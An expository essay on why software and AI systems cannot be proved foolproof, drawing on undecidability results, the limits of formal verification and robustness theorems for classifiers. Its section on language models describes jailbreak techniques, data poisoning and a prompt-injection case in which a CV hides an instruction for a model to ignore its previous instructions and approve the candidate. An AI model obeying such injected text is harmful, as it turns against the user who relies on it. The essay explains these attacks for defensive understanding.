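# Why information systems cannot be made foolproof, and what follows for systems built on AI

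## What it would take for a computer system to be foolproof

An information system is a collection of computers, programs and data that people rely on for a job such as moving money, keeping medical records or steering a car. A foolproof one would never do the wrong thing, no matter who used it or what they did to it. Engineers seldom promise this about any large system. In January 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published a catalogue of the ways attackers manipulate AI systems and warned that "no foolproof method exists as yet for protecting AI from misdirection". Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist who co-wrote the catalogue, said that people are "selling snake oil" if they claim the field has solved the theoretical problems of securing AI.

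The warning covers only deliberate attacks, not the mistakes that AI systems make unprovoked, and the words "as yet" allow that somebody may still find a method. In the next edition of the catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic. They wrote that theoretical results imply that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions", and they described the design of defences as "inherently ad hoc and fallible". They compared this with cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under certain conditions. No comparable proof exists for the learning algorithms in wide use.

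This pessimism predates the current wave of AI. In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, Schneier (1999) wrote that he did not believe the makers of ordinary software would ever get security right. Whether he was correct depends a good deal on what "right" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

### Three claims about a cash machine

Here is the core of a program that decides whether a cash machine should pay:

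```
if amount <= balance:
    pay out amount
    balance = balance - amount
```

Nobody can call these lines right or wrong until someone has stated what they are for. That statement is the specification: what a system must do and must never do. For the withdrawal check it might run: the balance must fall by exactly the sum that comes out of the slot, and that sum must never exceed the balance. The bank could then make any of these claims:

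- The program cannot fail.
- Nobody knows of a fault in it.
- It fails less often than some stated number, say once in ten million withdrawals.

The program has a fault, meaning a defect in the system itself. Nothing in it rules out a negative amount. If a request arrives for minus 100, the condition holds because minus 100 is less than the balance, no money comes out, and the last line subtracts minus 100, which adds 100 to the account. The wrong balance is the failure, meaning the bad behaviour that appears when something triggers the fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard reference for this vocabulary, calls a fault "dormant" until something triggers it. This one could lie dormant for years on a machine whose keypad has no minus key.

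To support the claim that its withdrawal system cannot fail, the bank would have to account for every possible input. Testing them all is impractical. If the balance and the amount are each 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of them, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. A proof can cover all the pairs at once. If the system also requires the amount to be above zero, then every permitted withdrawal satisfies 0 < amount ≤ balance, and simple algebra shows that the new balance must lie between zero and the old one. Formal verification applies this approach in industry, using a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification.

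The proof's conclusion holds only if its assumptions are true. Suppose two machines serve the same account at the same moment. Both read a balance of 100, both approve a withdrawal of 100, and 200 leaves the bank. The algebra is still correct, but the conclusion depends on nothing else changing the balance while the code runs. It also depends on the dispenser counting notes properly and the power staying on. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure, and a proof about three lines of code leaves out most of them.

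The specification can be wrong as well. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out limited sums while its mainframes were busy overnight. It wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key, so they could check a PIN without contacting the bank. A thief with a card encoder discovered that he could replace the account number on his own card with somebody else's, type his own PIN, and draw on the victim's money. The machine checked that the PIN he typed matched the one on the card, but not that it belonged to the account. Even a proof that the program performed its check perfectly would not have prevented the fraud. Avizienis and colleagues allow for this by defining a system as failing if it departs from its specification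 or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

Banks have relied on the strongest claim, that the system cannot be wrong, in disputes with customers. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports a case in which a customer said she had not made a withdrawal and the bank's experts said she must have. The experts' conclusion depended on that claim. The customer's word prevailed, and the US Federal Reserve afterwards passed regulations that made banks refund disputed transactions.

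**"Nobody knows of a fault"** is an easy claim to make because it describes only who has looked for faults and how hard they looked. In 1982 Denning and Sacco published a protocol, a fixed exchange of three messages, for sharing encryption keys. According to Anderson and Needham, Abadi noticed twelve years later that anyone who received such a message could use it to impersonate the sender for as long as its timestamp stayed valid. Until 1994 a careful engineer could have said in good faith that the protocol had no known fault of this sort. A fault that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids is called a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to those who could fix it, so it cannot appear on their list of known faults.

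**"It fails less often than a stated rate."** Most engineering that works meets this kind of standard. Avizienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so they assume that some failures will occur. The lecture slides *Dependability foundations* give a design target for avionics of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), a rate the industry usually counts per hour of flight. Justifying such a number requires knowing what inputs the system will meet and how often it will meet each one. It is reasonable to expect that knowledge about passengers and weather, but not about thieves.

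### Chance and attack

A program's failure rate depends on its inputs as well as its code. In the earlier example of the negative withdrawal, customers using a keypad with no minus key never trigger the failure, so the rate is zero. But someone who finds a way to send messages directly to the bank's computer will trigger it on every attempt, even though the program is the same.

Anderson and Needham named the two situations after Murphy, of the law that whatever can go wrong will, and Satan. In Murphy's world inputs arrive by chance, so a rare fault rarely does damage. In Satan's, an opponent searches for the worst input and supplies it at the worst moment, so the fault's rarity hardly matters once he has found it. Schneier applied this to testing an encrypted telephone. You can check that it makes and receives calls, and try to eavesdrop and fail, and still have no idea whether it is secure.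 He went on to say that no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw, which is too strong, since a tester who happened to send a minus sign would have found the one above. But that would be luck, and an attacker can keep searching long after the testers have stopped. Schneier also said that a security review of version 1.0 reveals little about version 1.1.

What an attacker can find depends on what he knows and can reach, and designers record their assumptions about both in a threat model. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on AI by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, he can do little more than send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence it faces, and testing a defence without such attacks shows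 only how it holds up against attackers who make little effort to defeat it.

A threat model can be wrong, like any other specification. Anderson surveyed fraud in retail banking and found that designers had prepared for code-breakers, but most losses came from errors in implementation and management. Anderson and Needham give the example of a prepayment electricity meter system in which customers bought tokens that carried an amount of credit and a tariff. The designers protected the credit against tampering but not the tariff, so a token altered to charge a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour would run a meter almost for ever.

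### Programs that come from examples

Everything so far concerns programs that somebody wrote. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, and the way its makers arrive at it is quite different. Suppose that a company wants to recognise road signs:

1. Its developers collect photographs and attach the right answer to each one.
2. They set up a very long formula that turns the brightness of the pixels into a guess. The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which at first have no useful values.
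3. A training procedure runs a photograph through the formula, measures how far the guess lies from the right answer (the measure is the loss function), and shifts the weights slightly so as to shrink the gap. It does this again and again, over the whole collection.
4. The developers fix the weights, count the correct answers on photographs that played no part in the training, and put the model to work if the score is good enough.

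Nobody writes a rule for what a stop sign looks like. With the withdrawal check, a programmer can find the faulty line and add the missing condition. When the sign reader mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, there is no single line to correct, because the error comes from the joint effect of all the weights. The developers can train it further on more pictures, but this changes the weights and may change other answers too. Outsiders are in a worse position. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for hidden vulnerabilities in the way that they can often audit open-source code.

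The deeper difference is in the specification. After the card fraud, the bank's engineers could write down the requirement they had missed, that the PIN must belong to the account. No one can write the corresponding requirement for stop signs, a condition on pixels that every picture of a stop sign meets and no other picture does. If someone could, the company would not have needed to train a model. Developers can often state a partial requirement, for instance that a change too small for a person to notice must not alter the answer. An adversarial example violates this requirement because it is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that the model gets it wrong. NIST gives the example of a stop sign with a few markings that make an autonomous vehicle misread it as a speed limit sign.

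Because learned models have no full specification, developers judge them mostly by their score on examples, which measures how often they are right under ordinary conditions. Vassilev and colleagues call this average-case performance and distinguish it from robustness, which is performance in the worst case. They report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on robustness. Training also gives attackers an opening that hand-written programs lack, because anyone who supplies examples helps to shape the model. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, who co-wrote the catalogue, said in NIST's announcement that an attacker can corrupt a model by controlling a few dozen training samples, a tiny share of the whole. Training sets are far too large for people to check by hand.

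The contrast between ordinary software and learned models is not absolute, because much ordinary software also lacks a full specification or, like the bank's, has a wrong one. A learned model also runs inside ordinary code, which has the usual faults.

### Language models and agents

A language model is trained on text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. It produces sentences, computer code or refusals by repeating this step. Developers train it further, again using examples, to follow instructions and decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon. The refusals are therefore learned behavior, and no code enforces them. A jailbreak is user input that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues list many techniques, including role-play and translating the request into a less common language.

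In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source reaches a language model, which follows it as if it were an instruction. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this problem, because he thinks language models have no built-in way to tell instructions from data.

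The harm grows with what the model can do. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, through which it takes actions over many steps. Software around the model reads its output, carries out the action it names, and feeds the result back to the model to get the next step. Each result adds text to the model's input, and strangers may have written some of it. David C says that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, the possible damage is the same as if the attacker had direct access to those tools. He tells designers to plan for residual risk, the risk that remains after all chosen protections are in place, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate it.

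The bank's three claims can also be applied to the recruiter's model. The claim that it cannot fail has no clear meaning, since nobody can say exactly which CVs deserve an interview. The claim that nobody knows of a fault is false from the first day, because the model's weakness to injected text is public knowledge. The recruiter can measure the third, a failure rate, on last year's applications, but that rate holds only until a candidate starts trying out different wordings.

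There are two questions to answer from the evidence. The first is whether perfection is out of reach for ordinary software too. That depends partly on mathematics, since some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every possible program, and partly on what engineers have managed to build and prove. The second is whether learned systems fall further short of perfection than ordinary software does, or only make an old problem harder to ignore.

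## Theorems on what can be proved about programs

Simple algebra was enough to work out how the cash machine's withdrawal check behaves for all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved in 1936 that no program can reliably decide, for every program and every requirement, whether the program meets the requirement. This is true even for a requirement as simple as "this program eventually stops".

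The proof is short. Suppose somebody has written `halts(p, x)`, which takes the text of a program p and an input x, always finishes, and returns true if p would stop on x and false if p would run for ever. Anybody could then write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop for ever
    else: stop
```

A program is text, so `contrary` can take its own text as input. If `halts` returns true for that case, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops, so the answer is wrong either way. The argument relies only on `halts` always finishing and always being right, so no program can do both. Deciding whether programs stop is called the halting problem, and it was one of the first problems to be proved undecidable.

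Each candidate for `halts` has its own `contrary`, built from that candidate, so `contrary` is not a single program that defeats every checker. The candidate's maker can add a special case for its `contrary`, but the result is a new checker with a new `contrary`.

### From halting to a leaked secret

The theorem matters for security because it also rules out a general method for answering some questions that people care about more than whether a program stops. Any such method could be used to solve the halting problem.

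Say a bank wants a checker, `leakfree(p)`, that always finishes and returns true exactly when program p never prints the customer's PIN. Now take any program M and any input x. Somebody who wants to know whether M stops on x can write a wrapper around it:

```
wrapper():
    run M on x, sealed off from the PIN, and discard whatever it prints
    print the PIN
```

1. If M stops on x, the wrapper goes on to its last line and prints the PIN.
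2. If M runs for ever, the wrapper never gets to its last line. M could not see the PIN and its output went nowhere, so nothing leaks.
3. Therefore `leakfree(wrapper)` returns false exactly when M stops on x.

A program can write the wrapper for any M and x. Combining that program with a perfect leak checker would produce `halts`. Since `halts` cannot exist, neither can a perfect leak checker. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

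Rice's theorem extends the result beyond PINs to every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, a 2016 article on verification theory, gives the example that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the output is always the square of the input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check.

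### Viruses and access rights

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied the same argument to malicious code. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a procedure D can examine any program and decide correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen sketched a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs if, and only if, D's result is "not a virus". Either result would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

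Cohen noted that anyone can write a scanner for a particular virus, such as one whose first line is always 1234567, but the attacker can then change the line to 123456. He also pointed out that, under his definition, a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Separating harmful copying from useful copying requires a definition of legitimate use, which no theorem provides.

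*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) had already shown that undecidability arises in something that looks much simpler, the record of who may do what. The paper models this record as a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. If Sam creates two files, Code and Data, he owns both and can give Joe the right to execute one and read the other. Users change the table through commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of simple steps, such as entering a right, deleting one or creating a file. Commands contain no loops or branches.

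They asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could ever put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. No algorithm can answer this for every such system. The proof, as Rothstein (2005) outlines it in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, emulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Rights in the table stand for symbols on the tape, commands carry out the machine's steps, and newly created rows and columns supply more tape. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches its final state. The commands contain no loops, but users can supply the repetition by issuing commands as often as they like. The problem is undecidable even for systems in which rights can be added but never deleted, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

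### What a checker has to give up

These theorems rule out a checker that covers every program, always finishes and is always right, so a real tool must give up at least one of these properties. Suppose the M in the wrapper searches the even numbers above 2, one after another, for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for over 270 years when *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* used a ten-line program to make much the same point. A tool that examines this wrapper can pass it and perhaps miss a leak, reject it and perhaps raise a false alarm, or keep running without giving an answer.

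Everyday tools also involve this choice, on much more ordinary code. A compiler that guarantees that a function returns a whole number will typically reject one with a branch that returns text, even if that branch can never run. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, distinguishes tools that analyse more behaviour than the program really has, and so report flaws that do not exist, from tools that analyse only some of its behaviour and miss flaws that do. Fuzzing, which runs a program on masses of generated inputs, is of the second kind. Developers had fuzzed Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, for years before someone reading the code by hand found a one-line division by zero that an attacker could use to crash it. Böhme adds that too many false alarms can do the same damage as a miss, because the developer may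 overlook the real flaw among them.

A buyer can tolerate false alarms more easily if the programmer has to deal with them. A bank, for example, can refuse any program that does not pass its checker. The programmer must then write code that the checker can verify, which rules out some harmless programs.

### What people can still prove

Undecidability is a statement about all programs taken together. Harrison and colleagues compared this to grammars, the rules that define a programming language. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people write particular grammars and prove them unambiguous, and a mechanical test works for most of the languages in use. They hoped to find a similarly useful test for access rights, but found one only for systems whose commands each perform a single step, which they called "not terribly realistic". The textbook chapter *Foundational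 Results* recounts that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which security is decidable in time proportional to the system's size.

Mathematics cannot settle whether certain programs ever stop, but such programs are unusual. One of them searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* reports a version by Stefan O'Rear that is comparable to 100 to 200 lines of Python. Ordinary software, such as a payroll system, does not normally encode a problem of this kind. Its programmers usually have a reason for thinking that it works, and with enough work they can often turn that reason into a proof. People who do this professionally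 write the program and the proof together, and often restrict the program severely to make the proof possible.

Restricting the language can make every question decidable. If each program in a language has a fixed, finite number of states, a tool called a model checker can in principle go through all of them and compare the program's behaviour with the specification. Engineers have had such tools since the 1980s and use them mostly on hardware and small embedded controllers. Milder restrictions can leave hard questions unanswered. In a language where every loop must count down to zero, all programs stop, so the halting problem disappears. But the ten-line Goldbach program obeys that rule. It takes one even number at a time and always finishes, but it is still hard to determine whether any number will make it crash.

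### Real machines are finite

Unlike Turing's machine, a bank's computer has limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no further input and has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. A larger machine could determine with certainty whether it halts by simulating it for 2ⁿ steps. Halting and the PIN question are therefore decidable for real computers, but the difficulty is the time needed to simulate that many steps.

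| Memory | Number of states | Time to visit them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |
| 1 kilobyte | 10²⁴⁶⁶ | more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years |
| 8 gigabytes | a number with about 20 billion digits | |

Turing anticipated this. When Max Newman asked him on BBC radio in 1952 how long machines would need for their problems, he called time "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

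No method can avoid visiting the states in every case. The `contrary` argument also works with a step limit, so no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops within n steps much faster than by running it for n steps. Compact code does not help in the worst case either. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes a language with only true-or-false variables and function calls, without loops or recursion. Even there, verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but no time limit. The known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the program. Dividing a program into modules and checking each separately does not solve the problem in general, because correct parts can combine into a whole that nobody can analyse, as in Goldbach's program, which is a short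 loop around a correct test for primes.

Like undecidability, though, these costs are for the worst case, and the withdrawal check was nowhere near it.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects the objection. He argues that any program with a network connection or a person at the keyboard effectively has an infinite tape, because bandwidth limits how fast data arrives but not the total. This is true of a program that can store unlimited data elsewhere and fetch it back. But a program with n bits of memory that only receives data has at most 2ⁿ states of its own, however long the stream runs, so a checker could in principle explore them all by trying every possible next input in each state. Spring makes a stronger fallback argument by comparing the search space of even a modest isolated system to the ones that protect encrypted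 messages.

### What a proof takes on trust

Even when someone does the work of proving a program correct, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the card fraud described earlier showed what happens when the specification omits something. Böhme gives a more recent example, a picture-cropping tool that Google released in a 2018 version of Android. In 2023 researchers found that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file, so a user who had cut a card number out of a photograph might have sent it anyway. A proof that the tool displayed the right rectangle would have been valid but would not have prevented this leak. Even seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of confidentiality, needed a requirement about timing that nobody had written down until the Spectre attacks.

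The lack of a full specification limits proofs about learned models more than undecidability does. A neural network of fixed size produces each output after a fixed number of steps, so we know it will halt.

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that program verification is "bound to fail". Mathematicians come to trust a theorem, they said, through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, use it and try to break it, and nobody does this for proofs about programs. The history of the access-rights paper suggests that they overrated the social process. Researchers had cited that paper hundreds of times before Tripunitara and Li, decades later, reported two errors in it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. One was in the proof that whenever a right can leak in a single-step system, a reasonably short sequence of commands demonstrates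 the leak. Several textbooks had reprinted this proof, which wrongly assumed that deletions make no difference to whether a right can leak. The main theorem stands, and so does the claim about single-step systems, for which Tripunitara and Li supply a correct proof, but a machine checking the original proof would probably have caught the mistake at once.

It would not have caught the other problem they noticed. The question in the 1976 paper is whether a right can appear where it did not exist "before", which could mean in the original table or a moment earlier. The formal definition uses the second meaning, so deleting a right and restoring it counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li think the first meaning was probably intended. Only people can judge whether a formal statement expresses what they meant, and on that point De Millo and his colleagues still have a reasonable argument.

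The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object but not about the physical machine that runs it, which people can know only by observation. According to Spring, one side of this debate studies a running program by modelling and induction, "like a pond or a star system". Processor faults support Fetzer's argument. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) cites a fault in a family of AMD chips, made public in 2023, that leaked data between programs that were supposed to be isolated, regardless of what had been proved about their source code.

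**Trust in tools** leads to a regress, because trusting a program requires trusting the compiler that built it, and that compiler was itself built by a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, demonstrated the problem in a lecture published in 1984. He started with a compiler that could compile itself. He added code that inserted a back door whenever it compiled the login program, and that inserted the same added code whenever it compiled a compiler. He then removed the addition from the source but kept the compiled version. Someone reading the source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the supplied compiler would produce another compiler that inserts the back door.

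As a defence, Cohen proposed writing a login program so different from the original that the doctored compiler would not recognise it. That may defeat one such compiler, but the defender still has to trust something else. A proof-checking program also depends on a compiler and a processor, and the automatic solvers behind many proofs have had bugs. Engineers can make the trusted part small and examine it closely, but they cannot eliminate it.

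*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows why watching a system cannot replace a proof that it is secure. A break-in proves that a password can lead to a bad outcome, but no period of safe use proves that it never will, because a break-in may still happen later. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which proves neither that the password is secure nor that it is insecure.

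He points out that an expert's claim that only passwords with some property X are secure cannot be refuted. Refuting it would require a secure password without X, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. New attacks can therefore add precautions to the list, but no observation can remove one. Such claims are untestable because they set no time limit. The claim that thieves will guess a password within a year can be tested, as can a claimed failure rate over a stated period.

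Formal proofs have this problem too, because they start from assumptions about the attacker. If the designers wrongly assume that he cannot do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but nothing will ever reveal a wrong assumption that he can. Herley does not consider this a flaw in proofs that a protection is sufficient under stated assumptions, which is often what people need.

### Must every large system have flaws?

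In a 2024 paper, Böhme combines most of these limits into a theory. He concludes that people must in general assume that any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws, and supports this with nine challenges in three groups.

| Group | Challenge | How it lets an attacker in | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Unknown unknowns | Nobody knew that the requirement mattered | Cases |
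| Properties | Operationalisation | The attack obeys the rule as written and defeats its purpose | Cases |
| Reasoning | Assumptions | Something that the analysis took for granted is false | Cases |
| Reasoning | Abstractions | The attack works at a level that the model leaves out, such as the processor | Cases |
| Reasoning | Non-universal claims | The tests covered only some of the program's runs | Logic and cases |
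| Reasoning | Fundamental limits | No general procedure settles the question | Theorems |
| Society and technology | Infinite regress of trust | A trusted tool or component is itself faulty | Argument and cases |
| Society and technology | Competing points of view | Speed, cost or convenience won over security | Cases |
| Society and technology | Incentive | The system looked secure because nobody had reason to attack it | Argument and cases |

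Only the row on fundamental limits is based on theorems: Gödel's, Rice's, Cohen's, and one by Landi on whether two references in a program can point to the same place in memory. They show that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but not that any particular program is unsafe. Even a large system could be free of flaws without anyone being able to certify it.

Spring makes the leap more openly, concluding largely from Rice's theorem that there are always more undiscovered vulnerabilities in any modern deployed software. He goes wrong partly by taking "undecidable" to mean "uncountable". The programs that halt can be put in a numbered list, even though halting is undecidable. Rice's theorem is compatible with a given program having three vulnerabilities or none.

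Böhme's argument does not really depend on the theorems. In his 2025 article he gives two reasons why nobody can guarantee that a system is free of flaws: the unknown unknowns, and the gap between a model and the running system. Both are generalisations from experience rather than theorems, though the evidence for them is impressive. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, for example, one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, which some of the world's best-funded security teams defend. But the examples come from systems that somebody had a reason to attack, and Böhme never puts a number on "sufficiently large". Herley's argument also applies here. No observation could refute the claim that every large system has a flaw, because nobody can observe that a system has none.

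The conclusion is therefore unproven as a law of nature, but it seems right to methodical designers as a rule for planning, because preparing for a flaw that is not there wastes some money, while relying on there being none may lose the whole system. Böhme likewise wants engineers to attack a system even after they have proved it secure, find which assumption or requirement let the attack through, correct it and prove the system again. He would measure security by what the next successful attack costs the attacker.

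## Theorems on the robustness of learned models

The makers of a road-sign reader would like to prove that it meets at least the partial requirement mentioned earlier, that a change too small for a person to notice must not alter the answer. In 2018 several groups of mathematicians and computer scientists asked whether any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) could meet this requirement. Some of their theorems imply that none can, but each theorem rests on an assumption about the data, and much of the later debate has been about whether photographs satisfy these assumptions.

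### Why errors lie close to most inputs

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a problem simple enough to analyse completely. A classifier must decide which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres have radius 1 and 1.3 in a space of 500 dimensions. They trained an ordinary neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no mistakes. They then searched for mistakes by moving points along their own sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the nearest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

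The reason is geometric and is easiest to see with the bell curve. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number comes independently from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The typical length of such an input, meaning its straight-line distance from the origin, is √150,528, or about 388. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs.

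1. Put all the errors on one side of a flat boundary, so that the classifier is wrong exactly when the first number exceeds some threshold. A standard normal number exceeds 3.09 one time in a thousand, so the threshold is 3.09.
2. Half of all inputs have a first number above zero. Raising that number by at most 3.09, and leaving the other 150,527 alone, turns any of them into an error.
3. No other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem from the 1970s, a flat boundary is the best case for the defender. Any error region that holds 0.1% of the probability therefore lies within 3.09 of at least half of all inputs.

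A change of 3.09 is less than 1% of the input's typical length of 388. The number of dimensions affects the typical length but not the 3.09, so the change is small relative to large inputs but not to small ones. In three dimensions, the typical length would be about 1.7. Improving the classifier's accuracy increases the distance very slowly. If it made a million times fewer errors, or one in a billion, the distance would only rise from 3.09 to 6.0.

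*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality to noisy copies of real photographs, because the added noise can follow a bell curve even though photographs do not. One of the models tested mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of the noisy copies, which lay about 31 units from the clean picture. If the model's boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 units from the clean picture. An attack found one at 0.189 units. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the result for the clean picture is a measurement, but it suggests that a strange boundary is not needed to explain why errors are so near.

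All this starts from a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such theorems from those that hold even for a classifier with no ordinary errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem of the second kind. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible images fill a cube, and let a classifier divide the cube among its classes. At least one class receives no more than half. The rest of the cube is then so large that, in many dimensions, almost every point lies a short distance from it. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of an image that gets another label, with probability at least

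1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread over the cube.

Whether the formula guarantees anything depends on U. At ε = 10, the size of change in the paper's own illustrations, the factor that multiplies U is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁷⁵, but U can be large enough to outweigh it. If every image in the class had all 150,528 of its numbers in the lower half of the range, U would be at least 2^150,528, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The formula would then guarantee nothing, though that would not prove that the class is safe.

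### Photographs and the human eye

These proofs don't depend on training, so they would apply equally to a sign-reading program written by hand or to a person looking at signs. But people are fairly reliable at recognising objects despite small changes, so either human vision is less robust than it seems or photographs violate the proofs' assumption.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed the second possibility in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of any region lies close to its surface. An image that keeps its classification under any small change must lie deeper inside, where there is almost no volume. So a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a minute part of the space. For images of 150,528 numbers, scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and changes of up to 0.01, nearly all images of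 that class must fit into less than 10⁻⁶⁵³ of the volume that the classifier assigns to it. They also proved a converse, that a robust classifier exists if the classes are concentrated in small regions that are far enough apart. This does not contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose bound rules nothing out for such data. The proof does not in general show how to find the classifier.

Human vision is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can compute the most damaging change for a human eye as an attacker can for a network. But there was already reason to doubt the assumption that data is spread out. Shafahi and colleagues took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this adds dimensions without making the fundamental limit any worse, relative to the length of the image. They then compared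 enlarged digits of 3,136 numbers each with CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, and found the photographs far easier to attack. The variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of pixels. "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" calls its own question "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) leaves open whether natural images are crowded enough to permit a robust classifier. As I read the mathematics, citing these theorems as proof that robust vision is impossible would go too far.

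### What a larger model makes possible

Even where a robust classifier exists, a model may need a great many weights to express it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, took n training examples of d numbers each and a model with p weights. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a low constant cannot be thrown far by a small alteration. They proved that any model which fits the training data too closely must have a constant of at least roughly

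√(nd / p)

A model fits its data "too closely" when its training error is below the noise level, the part of the labels that the inputs do not determine. Such a model has memorised some of the accidents in its data. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 numbers each. Ignoring fixed factors, a model that fits them this closely with 60,000 weights would have a constant of at least about 28. With nd weights, about 47 million, the law allows a constant of about 1.

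The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function of many variables takes nearly the same value on most of the data, so the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches n partly random labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can express roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For any of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges into the law.

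Under the law, therefore, a small model that has memorised noisy data cannot be smooth, even if it was made by compressing a large one. A large model can be smooth, and Bubeck and Sellke showed that n(d + 1) weights are enough, by placing a small bump around each training example. But the law does not guarantee that training will find a smooth model, or that a model smooth enough on its training examples will be right about new ones. The law also does not apply if developers stop training before the model starts to fit the noise.

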